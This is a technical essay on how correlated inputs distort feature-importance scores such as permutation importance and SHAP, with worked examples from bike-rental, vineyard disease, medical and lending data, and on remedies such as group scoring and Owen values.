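A date column places each day on any long-term trend, such as a bike company's growth, and in the yearly cycle. It can also stand in for something the table lacks or measures badly, such as the weather or the hours of daylight. The column's importance score doesn't show how much each of these roles contributes.

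Month and season columns repeat every year, so they mainly capture the yearly cycle. In a linear model, a running count of days captures the trend, because the model can only fit a straight line to it. A decision tree can also use the count to capture the cycle, by splitting two years of data into winter, summer, winter and summer. Those splits may fit the past very well, but they don't help predict the cycle in the third year.

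A stand-in can collect a lot of credit. Suppose the four months have average temperatures of 5, 7, 15 and 17°C, and each day is 3 degrees above or below its month's average with equal probability. Suppose also that people respond only to the temperature:

rentals = 50 + 10 × temperature.

The monthly averages are still 100, 120, 200 and 220, but the variance is now 3,500, of which 900 is within months. Refitting without month doesn't reduce the explained variance, while refitting without temperature reduces it by 900. The Shapley values are still 1,300 for month and 2,200 for temperature, so month gets 37% of the credit even though nobody in this example acts on the date. If the table had no temperature column, month would get all of the 2,600 that the model could explain.

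Refitting can tell the two apart here only because temperature varies within a month.

A month column can still improve predictions once temperature is in the model, even if people don't respond to the calendar itself. Washington has its longest days in June but its hottest weather in July, so month can add information about daylight that temperature misses. It can also reflect school terms or tourist seasons.

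### The Washington bike data

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) holds the original version of the Capital Bikeshare data, with hourly and daily rentals for 2011 and 2012. The daily file has seven calendar columns: date, season, year, month, holiday, weekday and working day. The date and a list of public holidays determine the other six.

Published descriptions of the season codes differ. In UCI's column list, 1 is winter, 2 is spring, 3 is summer and 4 is fall. ISLP's *Bike sharing data*, the documentation for a statistics textbook's Python package, gives the same labels. Fanaee-T's *Bike Sharing Dataset*, the data's readme file, lists 1 as "springer", 2 as summer, 3 as fall and 4 as winter, and OpenML, a public library of datasets, repeats those labels. UCI's list is correct, because January days have the code 1. The wrong labels wouldn't change any importance score,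 but they would make spring look like the worst season for cycling.

The seasons in the data change around the 21st of the month, so March, June, September and December each contain days from two seasons. March, for example, has both winter and spring days. The date determines both the month and the season, but the month alone determines the season only in the other eight months.

Shuffling any of these columns creates many rows whose values contradict each other. Shuffling month gives about two thirds of the rows a month that never occurs in their season. If the table has a running day count, shuffling it gives about 96% of the rows a count that contradicts their month or year. Altmann shuffles weekday and gets a Wednesday marked as a non-working day, which could only happen on a public holiday. Leaving holidays aside, shuffling weekday creates this kind of contradiction in about 41% of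 rows.

According to *Data and Models*, season shares information with temperature and with the rental count of two days before. Shuffling season therefore produces winter days at 30°C, which are extremely unlikely but not contradictory. The current edition of Molnar's textbook leaves out month and day count, but the rental count of two days before can supply much of the same information because it varies with both the company's growth and the time of year.

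In *Exploring Tools for Interpretable Machine Learning*, the blogger juanitorduz used an earlier version that still had the season, month, year and day count. He deliberately kept both season and month to see how the explanation tools would react. The post compares a boosted-tree model with a lasso that includes products of pairs of inputs. Both were trained on the first 584 days, up to early August 2012.

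Permutation importance ranked day count and temperature in the top three for both models. juanitorduz interprets day count as representing the trend and temperature as representing the yearly cycle. That seems right for the lasso, but the tree model could have also used day count to capture some of the yearly cycle. Month and season had different ranks in the lasso even though they carry much the same information.

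The boosted trees never used the year column. juanitorduz had expected it to matter because rentals in 2012 looked different from those in 2011. But a day count of 365 or more means 2012, so a tree can split on the count instead. A reader who saw only that year had zero importance might conclude that rentals hadn't grown.

The lasso's weights are just as easy to misread. July has a weight of +984, one of the largest in the model, but the product of July and temperature has a weight of −925, and the product of summer and temperature has a weight of −833. Because juanitorduz had standardised temperature, the +984 applies to a July day at the average temperature of the whole training period, which is colder than any July day in Washington. On a real July day, the two negative weights also lower the prediction, so the model isn't predicting 984 extra bikes for July.

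The training period also confounds the growth trend with the seasonal cycle, because it includes September to December only once, in 2011, before most of the growth. If rentals were low that November, the data can't show how much was due to the time of year and how much to the company being smaller. Only the model's assumptions about the shape of the trend separate the two.

Both models did much worse on the remaining days. Root mean squared error rose from 462 to 1,168 bikes for the lasso and from 263 to 1,148 for the trees. Trees can't continue a trend, because they handle any later day count the same way as the last ones in the training data. juanitorduz computed permutation importance on the training days, so the high score for day count shows that the models relied on it to fit the past, not that it helped them predict the autumn of 2012.

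### Vineyard disease: more credit for weather, better predictions from the calendar

Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, compared the SHAP importance of features with how much they help prediction. Their models used the previous 30 days of data to predict whether a new period of mildew risk would begin in a vineyard three to seven days later. They trained the models on data from 2020 and 2021, tuned them on 2022 and tested them on 2023, which had eight such events.

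Four calendar inputs encoded the month and the day of the year as sine and cosine pairs. Of the other 22 inputs, one marked missing days and the rest described humidity, temperature and rainfall. In a boosted-tree model with all 26 inputs, the weather inputs got about 79% of the total SHAP credit (humidity 34.3%, temperature 28.7% and rainfall 16.0%), and the calendar inputs got 21.1%.

They also trained models on each group of inputs alone. The table shows the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen day before an event than to a randomly chosen other day, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LSTM and TCN are neural networks for sequences.

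| Model | Calendar only | Weather only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.900 | 0.638 | 0.732 |
| Boosted trees | 0.842 | 0.651 | 0.755 |
| LSTM | 0.902 | 0.646 | 0.898 |
| TCN | 0.913 | 0.645 | 0.880 |

The calendar-only models clearly did better than the weather-only ones, and adding weather inputs to the calendar inputs lowered this score for all four model types. Even a table of how often events had followed in each month of the training years scored 0.830 and caught six of the eight events, compared with an average of 3.8 for the weather-only boosted trees.

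One possible reason the weather still got most of the credit is that it had 22 of the 26 inputs, or 85%. When Dimitrovski and colleagues adjusted for the number of columns, the calendar got 1.37 times the average credit per column, more than humidity (1.11), temperature (1.07) or rainfall (0.69). Another possible reason is that they added up the sizes of the columns' scores, ignoring sign, so two humidity columns that push a prediction in opposite directions both count towards humidity's share instead of cancelling.

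Temperature also indicates the time of year, so a model can get part of the seasonal signal from it. Dimitrovski and colleagues found that 69% of the credit went to observations at least two weeks old, and they suggest that these observations may partly reflect the season rather than an early sign of disease.

Overfitting probably also explains part of this. The boosted trees had 780 columns, one for each input on each of the 30 days, but only 452 training examples, 75 of them positive. With so few examples, a model can easily learn weather patterns that don't recur the next year, and SHAP assigns importance to those too. Adding weather did help the boosted trees in one way, by reducing the number of separate runs of false alarms from 5.0 to 3.2.

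The study doesn't show that weather is unimportant for mildew. It covers one vineyard and one test year, and eight events are too few to distinguish a model that detects seven from one that detects six. More importantly, the disease labels came from records of fungicide spraying. If the growers sprayed at about the same time every year, the calendar would predict the spraying well whether or not it predicted the disease.

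### How the coding of a date changes its scores

A model can't use "July" directly, so the analyst has to turn it into numbers. The most common way is to create one column per month, with a 1 in the column for that row's month and 0 in the others. juanitorduz's 11 inputs became 35 columns this way.

The scores of the separate columns depend on arbitrary choices. The table gives permutation scores for three ways of writing the same linear model, using the earlier example of four months with rentals of 100, 120, 200 and 220.

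| Weights on the four month columns | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 120, 200, 220, with no constant | 3,750 | 5,400 | 15,000 | 18,150 |
| 0, 20, 100, 120, added to a constant of 100 | 0 | 150 | 3,750 | 5,400 |
| −60, −40, 40, 60, added to a constant of 160 | 1,350 | 600 | 600 | 1,350 |

Month 1 has the lowest importance in the first two versions and ties for the highest in the third, although the versions make identical predictions for every real day. Shuffling one column at a time creates days that belong to two months or to none, and the versions make different predictions for those days. Shuffling all four columns together gives an importance of 5,200 in every version.

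A sine and cosine pair places the days of the year on a circle, so that 31 December is next to 1 January. For day t of a 365-day year, the columns are sin(2πt/365) and cos(2πt/365). Neither column alone determines the date, since every value except the highest and lowest occurs on two different days.

The split of importance between the sine and cosine columns depends on the date from which days are counted. Suppose a linear model predicts a smooth yearly wave that peaks on 15 July. If the count starts on 1 January, the cosine column gets 95% of the pair's permutation importance and the sine column gets 5%. If it starts on 1 April, the cosine column gets 6% and the sine column gets 94%, even though the predicted wave is the same.

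A day number from 1 to 365 captures the date, month and season in one column, but a linear model can hardly use it. If rentals peak in the middle of the year and fall off equally on both sides, the best straight line is flat and the day number gets an importance score of about zero. A decision tree can split the same column into seasons and give it a high score.

Kreusel and colleagues measured how much the way calendar features are coded affects forecast accuracy. They tested four large pretrained forecasting models on nine hourly series, including the Washington bike data, and coded the hour, weekday and holidays in seven ways. Three were conventional: plain numbers, one column per category, and sine and cosine pairs. The other four replaced each category with average past demand, such as the average for Mondays at 8 a.m. The study didn't include month or season.

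All seven codings carried the same calendar information. Yet the worst coding gave errors 5% to 10% higher than the best on ordinary days, depending on the model, and 44% to 83% higher on holidays.

The way an input is coded can also change the result of a test that compares models with and without it. On ordinary days in the bike data, the TabPFN-TS-3 model had a scaled error of 0.898 without calendar columns. Adding one column per category reduced the error to 0.847, but adding sine and cosine pairs instead raised it to 0.961. An analyst who tried only the pairs would conclude that calendar information made predictions worse.

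The researchers computed SHAP scores for two of the codings based on average demand. These models can run with inputs missing, so the calculation left columns out and created no impossible rows. The calendar columns got 20% to 34% of the credit on holidays and at most 14% on other days. When a separate column carried the holiday averages, most of the holiday credit moved to it in three of the four models. The study has no SHAP scores for the conventional codings, such as one column per category or sine and cosine pairs, so it can't show how credit would differ between them.

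The models also received 8,192 hours of past demand, nearly a year, and could learn the weekly pattern from that. The calendar columns' small share of the importance on ordinary days therefore doesn't mean that the day of the week hardly affects traffic or bike rentals. A large share doesn't prove that the columns are useful either. On ordinary days, their share was larger for TimesFM-3 than for Chronos-2, although both codings made TimesFM-3's forecasts slightly worse.

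### What "month matters most" supports

The claim that month is the most important feature means different things depending on how importance was scored. Permutation importance supports it only for the model that was scored. If the score comes from refitting the model without each column, the claim means that month is the hardest single column to replace, which is a strong result when season and temperature are also in the table. A high conditional SHAP score may only mean that month helps predict temperature.

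None of these results shows that season or weather matters little, or that people respond to the calendar itself.

A better test trains models on different sets of inputs and compares their errors on the same later period:

| First model | Second model | What a lower error in the second model would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Month | Months within a season differ |
| Weather | Weather and month | Month carries something that the weather columns lack |
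| Month | Month and weather | Weather matters beyond the usual pattern of the year |
| Month | Month and day count | There is a trend as well as a cycle |

In the temperature example, a model with only the month has an error of 900, and a model with only the temperature has an error of 0. Adding the month to the temperature model doesn't change the error, so month was a stand-in for temperature. For real bike rentals, adding the month might well reduce the error. The analyst could then add the hours of daylight to both the temperature model and the model with temperature and month. If month no longer reduced the error, it had been standing in for daylight.

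The test period should be at least one whole year that comes after the training data. If the analyst picks test days at random, a tree with a day count can predict each one from the days just before and after it, which makes the day count look more useful than it would be in a real forecast. The training data should cover several years, so that each month occurs at different points of the trend. Repeating the comparison with more than one coding of the month also helps, since a poor coding can hide a real gain.

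## What simulations and applied studies have measured

Researchers usually measure the distortion from correlated features by generating artificial data from a formula they choose, training models on it and comparing the importance scores with the formula. They can't measure it with the Washington bike data because nobody knows how important month really is there. How much distortion they find depends heavily on what they count as the correct score.

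### The Bank of England staff simulation

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, published a simple test of this kind in *Explainability in machine learning*. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation between pairs of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit-risk and economic data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise.

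One study trained a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, then ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies. For the top ten inputs, it compared each ranking with the ranking of the true coefficients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. It repeated the whole test 500 times.

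Agreement was close to 1 with independent inputs. With correlated inputs, the median was mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the model and method, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, inputs with one of the three largest coefficients fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation makes the methods unreliable. "Mild" is a little misleading, because half of the 1,225 pairs among the 50 inputs had correlations above about 0.20, and many weak correlations can add up. For example, if an input has a correlation of 0.2 with each of ten others that are independent of one another, those ten together explain 40% of its variance.

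A bigger problem is using the coefficients as the benchmark, because they describe how the data arose rather than what each model learned. If a forest relies on a feature that nearly duplicates the true driver, an explanation that correctly shows this will count as a failure. The drop in agreement therefore combines any mismatch between the model and the true formula with any mismatch between the explanation and the model.

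The linear regression could help to separate them. With 50,000 rows, it should recover the coefficients closely unless the noise is very large or some inputs are almost exact combinations of others. If the inputs have the same spread, permutation importance and marginal SHAP both rank a linear model's inputs by the size of their coefficients, however correlated the inputs are, so agreement for the regression should have stayed near 1. But Cickovic and Serafino summarise the drop as one range across all models and methods, and don't discuss the regression separately.

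The result is still a useful warning for analysts who want to learn what drives an outcome, because both errors affect them. It is much weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models.

How true scores are defined can determine which method looks most accurate. For Hooker and Mentch's ten-input simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated true scores that count only what each input adds to the others. These scores fall for the correlated pair when the correlation rises to 0.9. Ordinary permutation did not match them, while conditional versions came close for linear models and neural networks and were more variable for forests. Ordinary permutation would have looked right for the linear models if the true scores had been based on the coefficients, because its scores matched the coefficient formula.

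### Attribution maps from 360 neural networks

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, tried to tell the two errors apart. They used artificial maps of unusually warm or cold sea-surface temperatures, each with 460 ocean cells whose correlations were based on real ocean records. The outcome was the sum of 460 piecewise-linear functions, one per cell, so the true contribution of every cell was known.

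They tested nine correlation strengths and four training-set sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 maps. For each combination they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all. They explained the predictions with SHAP and with Input × Gradient, which multiplies each cell's value by how sharply the output responds to it. They also tried LIME, but dropped it because its explanations had almost no agreement with the true contributions.

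With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not reduce the explanations' average agreement with the true contributions. Average agreement rose at first, probably because the maps became simpler and the networks predicted better. But agreement varied considerably more between explanations, so some were much worse than average. With 1,000,000 training maps, agreement was nearly perfect at every level of correlation.

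The spread grew sharply only at the sixth of the nine levels, when the cells were nearly copies of each other. Under Krell and colleagues' formula for strengthening the correlations, two cells that started uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.50 at the third level, 0.85 at the fifth and 0.94 at the sixth. This result is much milder than the Bank of England staff's, but the tests also differ. Krell and colleagues compared the sizes of 460 contributions, which is less sensitive to small errors than comparing the exact order of ten inputs, and they didn't test trees.

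To find out where the spread came from, Krell and colleagues changed cells in the maps and checked whether the networks' outputs changed as the attributions implied. The attributions passed this check about equally well at all levels of correlation, so the researchers conclude that the explanations were roughly accurate and that the networks had learned different functions. This is plausible and fits Caraker and colleagues' finding that retraining changed rankings in 68% of 77 datasets. But the check replaces cell values without regard to neighbouring cells, so it tests only whether an attribution describes the network's response to maps altered in this way.

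Krell and colleagues also compared SHAP scores for whole blocks of cells with the summed scores of the cells in each block. The results were nearly identical, which they take as further evidence that correlation hadn't harmed SHAP. This argument is weaker because the two calculations must agree for any model that just adds up a function of each cell, and the networks were learning a formula of that kind.

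The ten networks' explanations tended to match the true contributions on maps where they agreed with each other. An analyst who doesn't know the true contributions can therefore train several networks and treat disagreement among their explanations as a warning. Agreement is less conclusive, because all the networks could rely on the same proxy for a cause missing from the data.

### Importance recovery in tabular foundation models

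Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, test whether tabular foundation models such as TabPFN recover importance as well as older models do. They compare each kind of importance score with its own true value, which they calculate exactly.

Some of their inputs, called signals, each have a correlated proxy that is not in the formula. Others come in redundant pairs, and the formula uses the average of each pair. The rest are unrelated to the output and to the other inputs. The table gives the true values under their definitions for a linear formula, when the correlation within each pair is 0.9.

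| Input | In the formula? | Value on its own | Value added to all the others | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that has a proxy | Yes | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Its proxy | No | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Each member of a redundant pair | Yes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated input | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy's Shapley score of 0.41 is therefore correct, even though the proxy has a coefficient of zero. The score would count as an error in a test that uses coefficients as the standard.

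Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated 48 scenarios, which combine 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 inputs, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and four types of formula. They ran each scenario 50 times with two foundation models, three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net. They estimated each input's value alone by training on only that input, its added value by refitting without it, and its Shapley share with a conditional method that divides up the model's accuracy. The next table gives the average rank agreement between these estimates and the true values for a formula with mostly curved effects. The rankings exclude inputs unrelated to everything.

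| True value | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Added to all the others | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Shapley share (10 inputs only) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.82 | −0.04 |

The elastic net shows how much of the error can come from the model. It fits a straight line to each input, so it can't learn most curved effects, and its rankings were almost worthless here. With a linear formula and the same scoring methods, its rankings were about as good as any other model's.

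The foundation models' clearest advantage, on the value of single inputs, may be partly due to how the boosted trees were tuned. To save computing time, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the trees' settings once, using all the inputs, and reused them when training on a single input. Settings that suit 50 inputs can easily overfit one, as they acknowledge. They also report that the foundation models did worse in a case with 1,000 rows, 50 inputs, a correlation of 0.9 and a formula made only of products of inputs. Their refitting scores picked out 67% and 57% of the inputs with added value, compared with 75% for the average boosted-tree model.

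Even good scores fell short of perfect rank agreement, partly because some inputs have exactly equal true values, so tiny estimation errors put them in an arbitrary order. This lowers the agreement but does little to mislead users. The conditional method also had an advantage because it used the known distribution of the inputs, which real users have to estimate.

Most of the reported figures average over the three levels of correlation, so the study is better evidence about which models recover feature importance well than about how much correlation worsens their estimates.

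### Deleting a low-scoring input

When inputs are strongly correlated, deleting those with the lowest scores can remove the useful ones first, as with the calendar columns. *Local MDI+* (2025) tested this with six inputs that affected the outcome, some that were only correlated with those six, and some that were independent of everything. Under very strong correlation, LIME and Tree SHAP on average ranked the independent inputs above the six that affected the outcome. The paper's proposed method still ranked those six highest, though its developers designed the test.

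*A machine learning approach for predicting CRISPR-Cas9 cleavage efficiencies* describes a random forest that predicts how well a gene-editing tool cuts DNA at a given site. Two of its inputs, an alignment score and the number of mismatches, measure how closely the tool's guide sequence matches the DNA. The researchers noticed that an input could get a low importance score just because a correlated input was present.

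They therefore built up a set of inputs instead of deleting from the bottom of the list. They started with the input that predicted best on its own, then repeatedly added whichever one improved predictions most, for 15 rounds, testing on guides left out of training. This avoids discarding both of two correlated inputs. But an input left out of the final set may still be informative, because a near-copy may have been added first. The procedure can also miss two inputs that help only in combination, such as two coin flips when the outcome depends on whether they match.

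*PhenoLink*, a web tool that links bacterial genes to traits, keeps only one gene from each highly correlated group before training. By default, it treats two genes as highly correlated if their linear correlation is above 0.98 and their rank correlation is above 0.95. This concentrates the group's importance in one gene and improves accuracy. A biologist still can't conclude that the retained gene causes the trait and the removed ones don't, because the data barely distinguish them.

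A low share of the credit can even go to the best predictors, as it did to the calendar inputs in the vineyard study.

### Treating a top-scoring input as a cause

Medical papers often use SHAP to list the main predictors of an outcome, and readers may think doctors should change those predictors. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* explains models of how patients respond to GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It warns that the leading predictors may be markers of severe disease or complicated treatment rather than causes of the response. For example, patients who take many other diabetes drugs might respond less well because doctors prescribe more drugs in severe cases. The number of drugs could get a high importance score even though stopping some of them wouldn't improve the response.

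*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* gives a similar warning about a model that predicts live births after fertility treatment. Embryo quality and the woman's age have high importance scores, but several predictors are correlated and determined together. If age affects embryo quality, the score for quality may include some of the effect of age. A laboratory technique that raised the quality grade without affecting the underlying biology might then barely increase the birth rate.

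Neither paper tests whether changing a top predictor would change the outcome. The warnings follow from the design, since both studies only observed patients.

Even the top-ranked input may change when a model is retrained, so another team could easily name a different "key predictor". Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on the breast cancer data and checked pairs of measurements whose order published studies had presented as settled. Mean concavity and mean concave points swapped places in 42% of comparisons, worst radius and worst perimeter in 36%, and mean radius and mean perimeter in 28%.

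Importance rankings also depend on the explanation method. In *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) compared rankings from different methods for models of severe storms and icy roads. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten inputs but gave only two or three the same rank. A list of the inputs likely to be important is therefore more trustworthy than their exact order.

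### Taking a near-zero score as proof of non-use

The most serious mistake may be to read a near-zero score as proof that a model doesn't use certain information. Race or sex may score zero in a lender's model that still treats groups very differently, because other inputs carry much of the same information. If the lender leaves the trait out of the inputs, the trait has no score. Cickovic and Serafino mention the Apple Card, a credit card that appeared in 2019 to give women lower limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input.

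*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a study of this problem in lending, describes two kinds of proxy, or stand-in, for a protected trait. A simple proxy is one input linked to the trait, while a complex proxy is a set of inputs that together are linked to it. Checking each input's correlation with the trait can find simple proxies but may miss complex ones.

*FairLint-DL* (2026) reports results for a neural network trained on the Adult census data, a standard dataset for predicting income. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group received favourable predictions 0.564 times as often as the other, so the low score did not mean that the groups had equal results. The paper infers that race affects predictions through correlated inputs. However, the ratio alone isn't enough to tell whether the network in effect reconstructs race or uses inputs, such as education, that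 differ between groups and also predict income.

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, tried to measure how much of a racial gap runs through other inputs. The data were 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State in 2022, of which lenders denied 17.0% from Black applicants and 9.5% from white ones. The analysis gave an adjusted gap of 7.9 percentage points and divided it as follows:

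| Route from race to denial | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 |
| Through debt relative to income | 2.4 |
| Through credit score | 1.6 |
| Through income | 1.4 |
| Through loan size relative to property value | 0.7 |

SHAP, applied to a boosted-tree model of the same decisions, assigned only 0.8 points to race, which is less than half of the gap.

However, the exact division is doubtful. The public records contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam estimated them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for refusal for the rest. The estimated score therefore depends partly on the decision it is supposed to explain. The proof behind the method also has a gap, because it allows unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, to affect both an applicant's finances and the decision, but one of its steps is valid only if there are no such factors. Nor is the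 study good evidence that SHAP understates the direct effect, because the 95% interval for that effect, 0.1 to 3.6 points, includes SHAP's value of 0.8.

The score can include some of the indirect influence if missing inputs are filled in differently. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) explains a model of data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Race scored higher under a causal version of Shapley values than under marginal SHAP, which measures only direct effects. The higher score depends on the analysts' assumption that race causally precedes some of the other inputs.

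Averages can also hide a trait's influence on part of the population. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes Babaei and colleagues' analysis of American mortgage data, in which race seemed to matter little across all applications but was highly influential for large loans. An auditor should therefore calculate the scores separately for different kinds of loan.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a test that uses the SHAP scores of all the inputs together. An auditor trains a second model to predict each person's protected trait from the scores that explain the first model's prediction for that person. If the second model does better than chance, the first model's explanations differ between the groups. The test can detect differences that cancel out in the results, as when a model favours a group through one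 input and penalises it through another.

Such a test is sensitive, but it doesn't distinguish unfair proxies from legitimate inputs. Since SHAP scores depend on the inputs' values, the second model can detect any input the lender uses whose values differ between groups, including income. Importance scores can't be used to determine whether a lender may use that input, which is a legal and ethical question.

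## Scoring correlated inputs as a group

Data from real days determine the total weight that the bike-rental model gives to season, month and date, but not how the model divides that weight among them. An analyst can score the total directly by treating the three columns as one input.

| Method | Calendar group | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the group's columns together | 5,000 | 800 |
| Refitting without the group | 2,500 | 400 |
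| SHAP with groups as players, on a dry July day | 50 | 20 |

These scores are the same for all weights a, b and c that sum to 1, so dry day always ranks second. It ranked first in several of the earlier tables that scored each column separately.

### Shuffling and removing columns together

To shuffle a group of features, the analyst moves each row's values for the whole group to another row as a block. To refit without the group, the analyst deletes all its columns and retrains the model. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, also train a model on one group alone and measure how much better it predicts than always guessing the average outcome.

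A simulation compared these scores on 1,000 rows with three groups of ten columns. The outcome was 2U + V plus a little noise, where U and V were independent hidden values. Group 1 contained noisy copies of U, group 2 contained near-copies of group 1's columns, and group 3 contained noisy copies of V. The model was a support vector machine.

| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
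| Shuffling the group | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Refitting without the group | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Training on the group alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |

Like season and month, groups 1 and 2 score zero under refitting because each can replace the other. Grouping therefore helps only if columns that can replace each other are in the same group.

Au and colleagues also built models by adding one group at a time, starting with the group that predicted best alone. Over 100 random splits of the data, group 1 came first 46 times and group 2 came first 54 times. Group 3 always came second and cut the squared error from 1.2 to 0.2. The remaining group improved the model enough to be added in only 15 splits, even though the threshold for adding a group was very low. This reveals that groups 1 and 2 are interchangeable, which the shuffling scores don't show.

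Training can also distort group scores. In another simulation by Au and colleagues, three independent groups of inputs affected the target through the same formula but had different correlations within each group. When the researchers shuffled the columns to score the groups in a random forest, the least correlated group scored less than half as much as the most correlated one. The first splits in the forest's trees mostly used columns from the highly correlated groups, the same pattern that Strobl and colleagues found for single inputs.

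### Shapley values with groups as players

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) replaces the single inputs in the Shapley formula with groups. The bike-rental example has two groups, the calendar and dry day. On a dry July day, the prediction is 170 with neither known, 220 with only the calendar known, 190 with only dry day known, and 240 with both known. The calendar adds 50 and dry day adds 20, whichever is added first.

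The method also saves a lot of computing. With 50 inputs in five groups, the formula has more than 10¹³ times fewer terms.

Season, month and date are now always known or unknown together, so filling in the unknown columns never pairs January with "summer". As a result, marginal and conditional SHAP give the same group scores here. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two methods' group scores match for any model if the groups are independent of each other. In real bike data, the choice between the methods still matters if calendar and weather are separate groups, because temperature depends on the time of year.

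Many analysts instead calculate SHAP values for the individual inputs and add them up within each group. Jullum and colleagues prove that this gives the same value as scoring the group as a unit if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. The bike-rental model meets both conditions. Its marginal scores of 50, 0 and 0 add up to 50, and so do its three conditional scores of 16.7.

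The sum can be wrong if the groups interact. The earlier model takes season, month and dry day as inputs, and predicts 200 rentals on warm, dry days and 100 on all others. On a warm, dry day, its prediction is 75 above average.

| Calculation | Season and month | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Groups as players | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Sum of conditional values | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| Sum of marginal values, if the formula is 100 + 100·s·r | 37.5 | 37.5 |
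| Sum of marginal values, if the formula is 100 + 100·s·m·r | 41.7 | 33.3 |

With ten copies of the calendar column, the conditional sum for the calendar would fall to 27.3, but the group's value stays at 37.5 with any number of copies. Scoring the copies as a group therefore answers Kumar and colleagues' complaint that listing a copy changes the scores, provided the analyst puts every copy in the group.

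Au and colleagues show that the sum and the group's value can differ only if three or more inputs from at least two groups interact, because interactions between two inputs cancel out. "Interaction" here includes redundancy, so two copies and dry day are enough to produce the difference in the second row.

This casts doubt on one of Jullum and colleagues' simulations, which used ten normally distributed inputs and a model with curved interactions between pairs of inputs in different groups. The sum and the group's value differed considerably even when the inputs were independent. The exact values should have been equal according to Au and colleagues' derivation, so the gap probably came from estimation error, since each estimate used only 1,000 random draws. Jullum and colleagues' other result, that the difference in linear models grows with the correlation between inputs, doesn't have this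 problem.

The choice matters when an analyst has split a categorical input into one column per value. Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest on four categorical census inputs and compared the two calculations for 5,000 people. The ranking of the inputs differed in 10% of cases.

Some studies ignore the signs of the scores and use only their sizes. With weights of (2, −1, 0), marginal SHAP gives season 100 and month −50. These scores add up to 50, but their sizes add up to 150. The vineyard study added the sizes. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting groups of medical inputs, instead averages the sizes over the group's members. With conditional SHAP, that average would give the calendar 16.7 and rank it below dry day again.

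### Dividing the total with Owen values

Readers who still want a score for each column can use Owen values, which average over only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. The members' scores always add up to the group's own value. In the warm, dry example, the conditional Owen values are 18.75 each for season and month and 37.5 for dry day.

The SHAP package calculates Owen values from a hierarchy of groups. According to SHAP's documentation, the total for a tightly dependent group then doesn't depend on how the model behaves when the group's features have contradictory values. This is correct, but the way the total is divided among the features can still depend on that behavior. In the earlier two-column model that predicts 500 for a warm season with a cold month, the Owen values are the same as the ordinary SHAP values. The marginal value function gives 125 for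 season and −75 for month, while the conditional one gives 25 for each. An analyst who uses Owen values therefore still has to choose between the two value functions.

### A forest with no important inputs

*Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, deletes near-copies of inputs instead of scoring them as a group. It uses the same breast cancer data on which Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings.

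The example trains a random forest of 100 trees, which classifies about 97% of the test patients correctly. It then shuffles each column ten times. On the training data, shuffling any one column lowers the accuracy by at most 0.012 on average, or about five of the 426 patients. On the test data, the changes in accuracy look like chance. None of the inputs seems to matter when shuffled alone, although the forest must be using some of them to classify patients so accurately.

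The explanation in scikit-learn's example is that when one column is shuffled, the forest can get the same information from a correlated one. Accuracy also hides small effects, because it changes only when a patient's predicted class flips, not when the forest only becomes less certain.

The example then goes through these steps:

1. Compute the rank correlation between every pair of columns. It measures how closely two columns put the patients in the same order, so it also detects curved relations that only rise or only fall.
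2. Define the distance between two columns as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation.
3. Merge the closest columns into clusters, then merge the closest clusters, and so on, using a standard rule called Ward's method.
4. Draw the merges as a tree and choose a cut-off by eye. The example uses 1.
5. Keep the first column in each cluster and delete the rest.
6. Train a new forest and shuffle its columns one at a time.

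The new forest's accuracy is also about 97%, so the deleted columns added little to the ones that remain. However, 143 test patients are too few to detect a small loss of accuracy.

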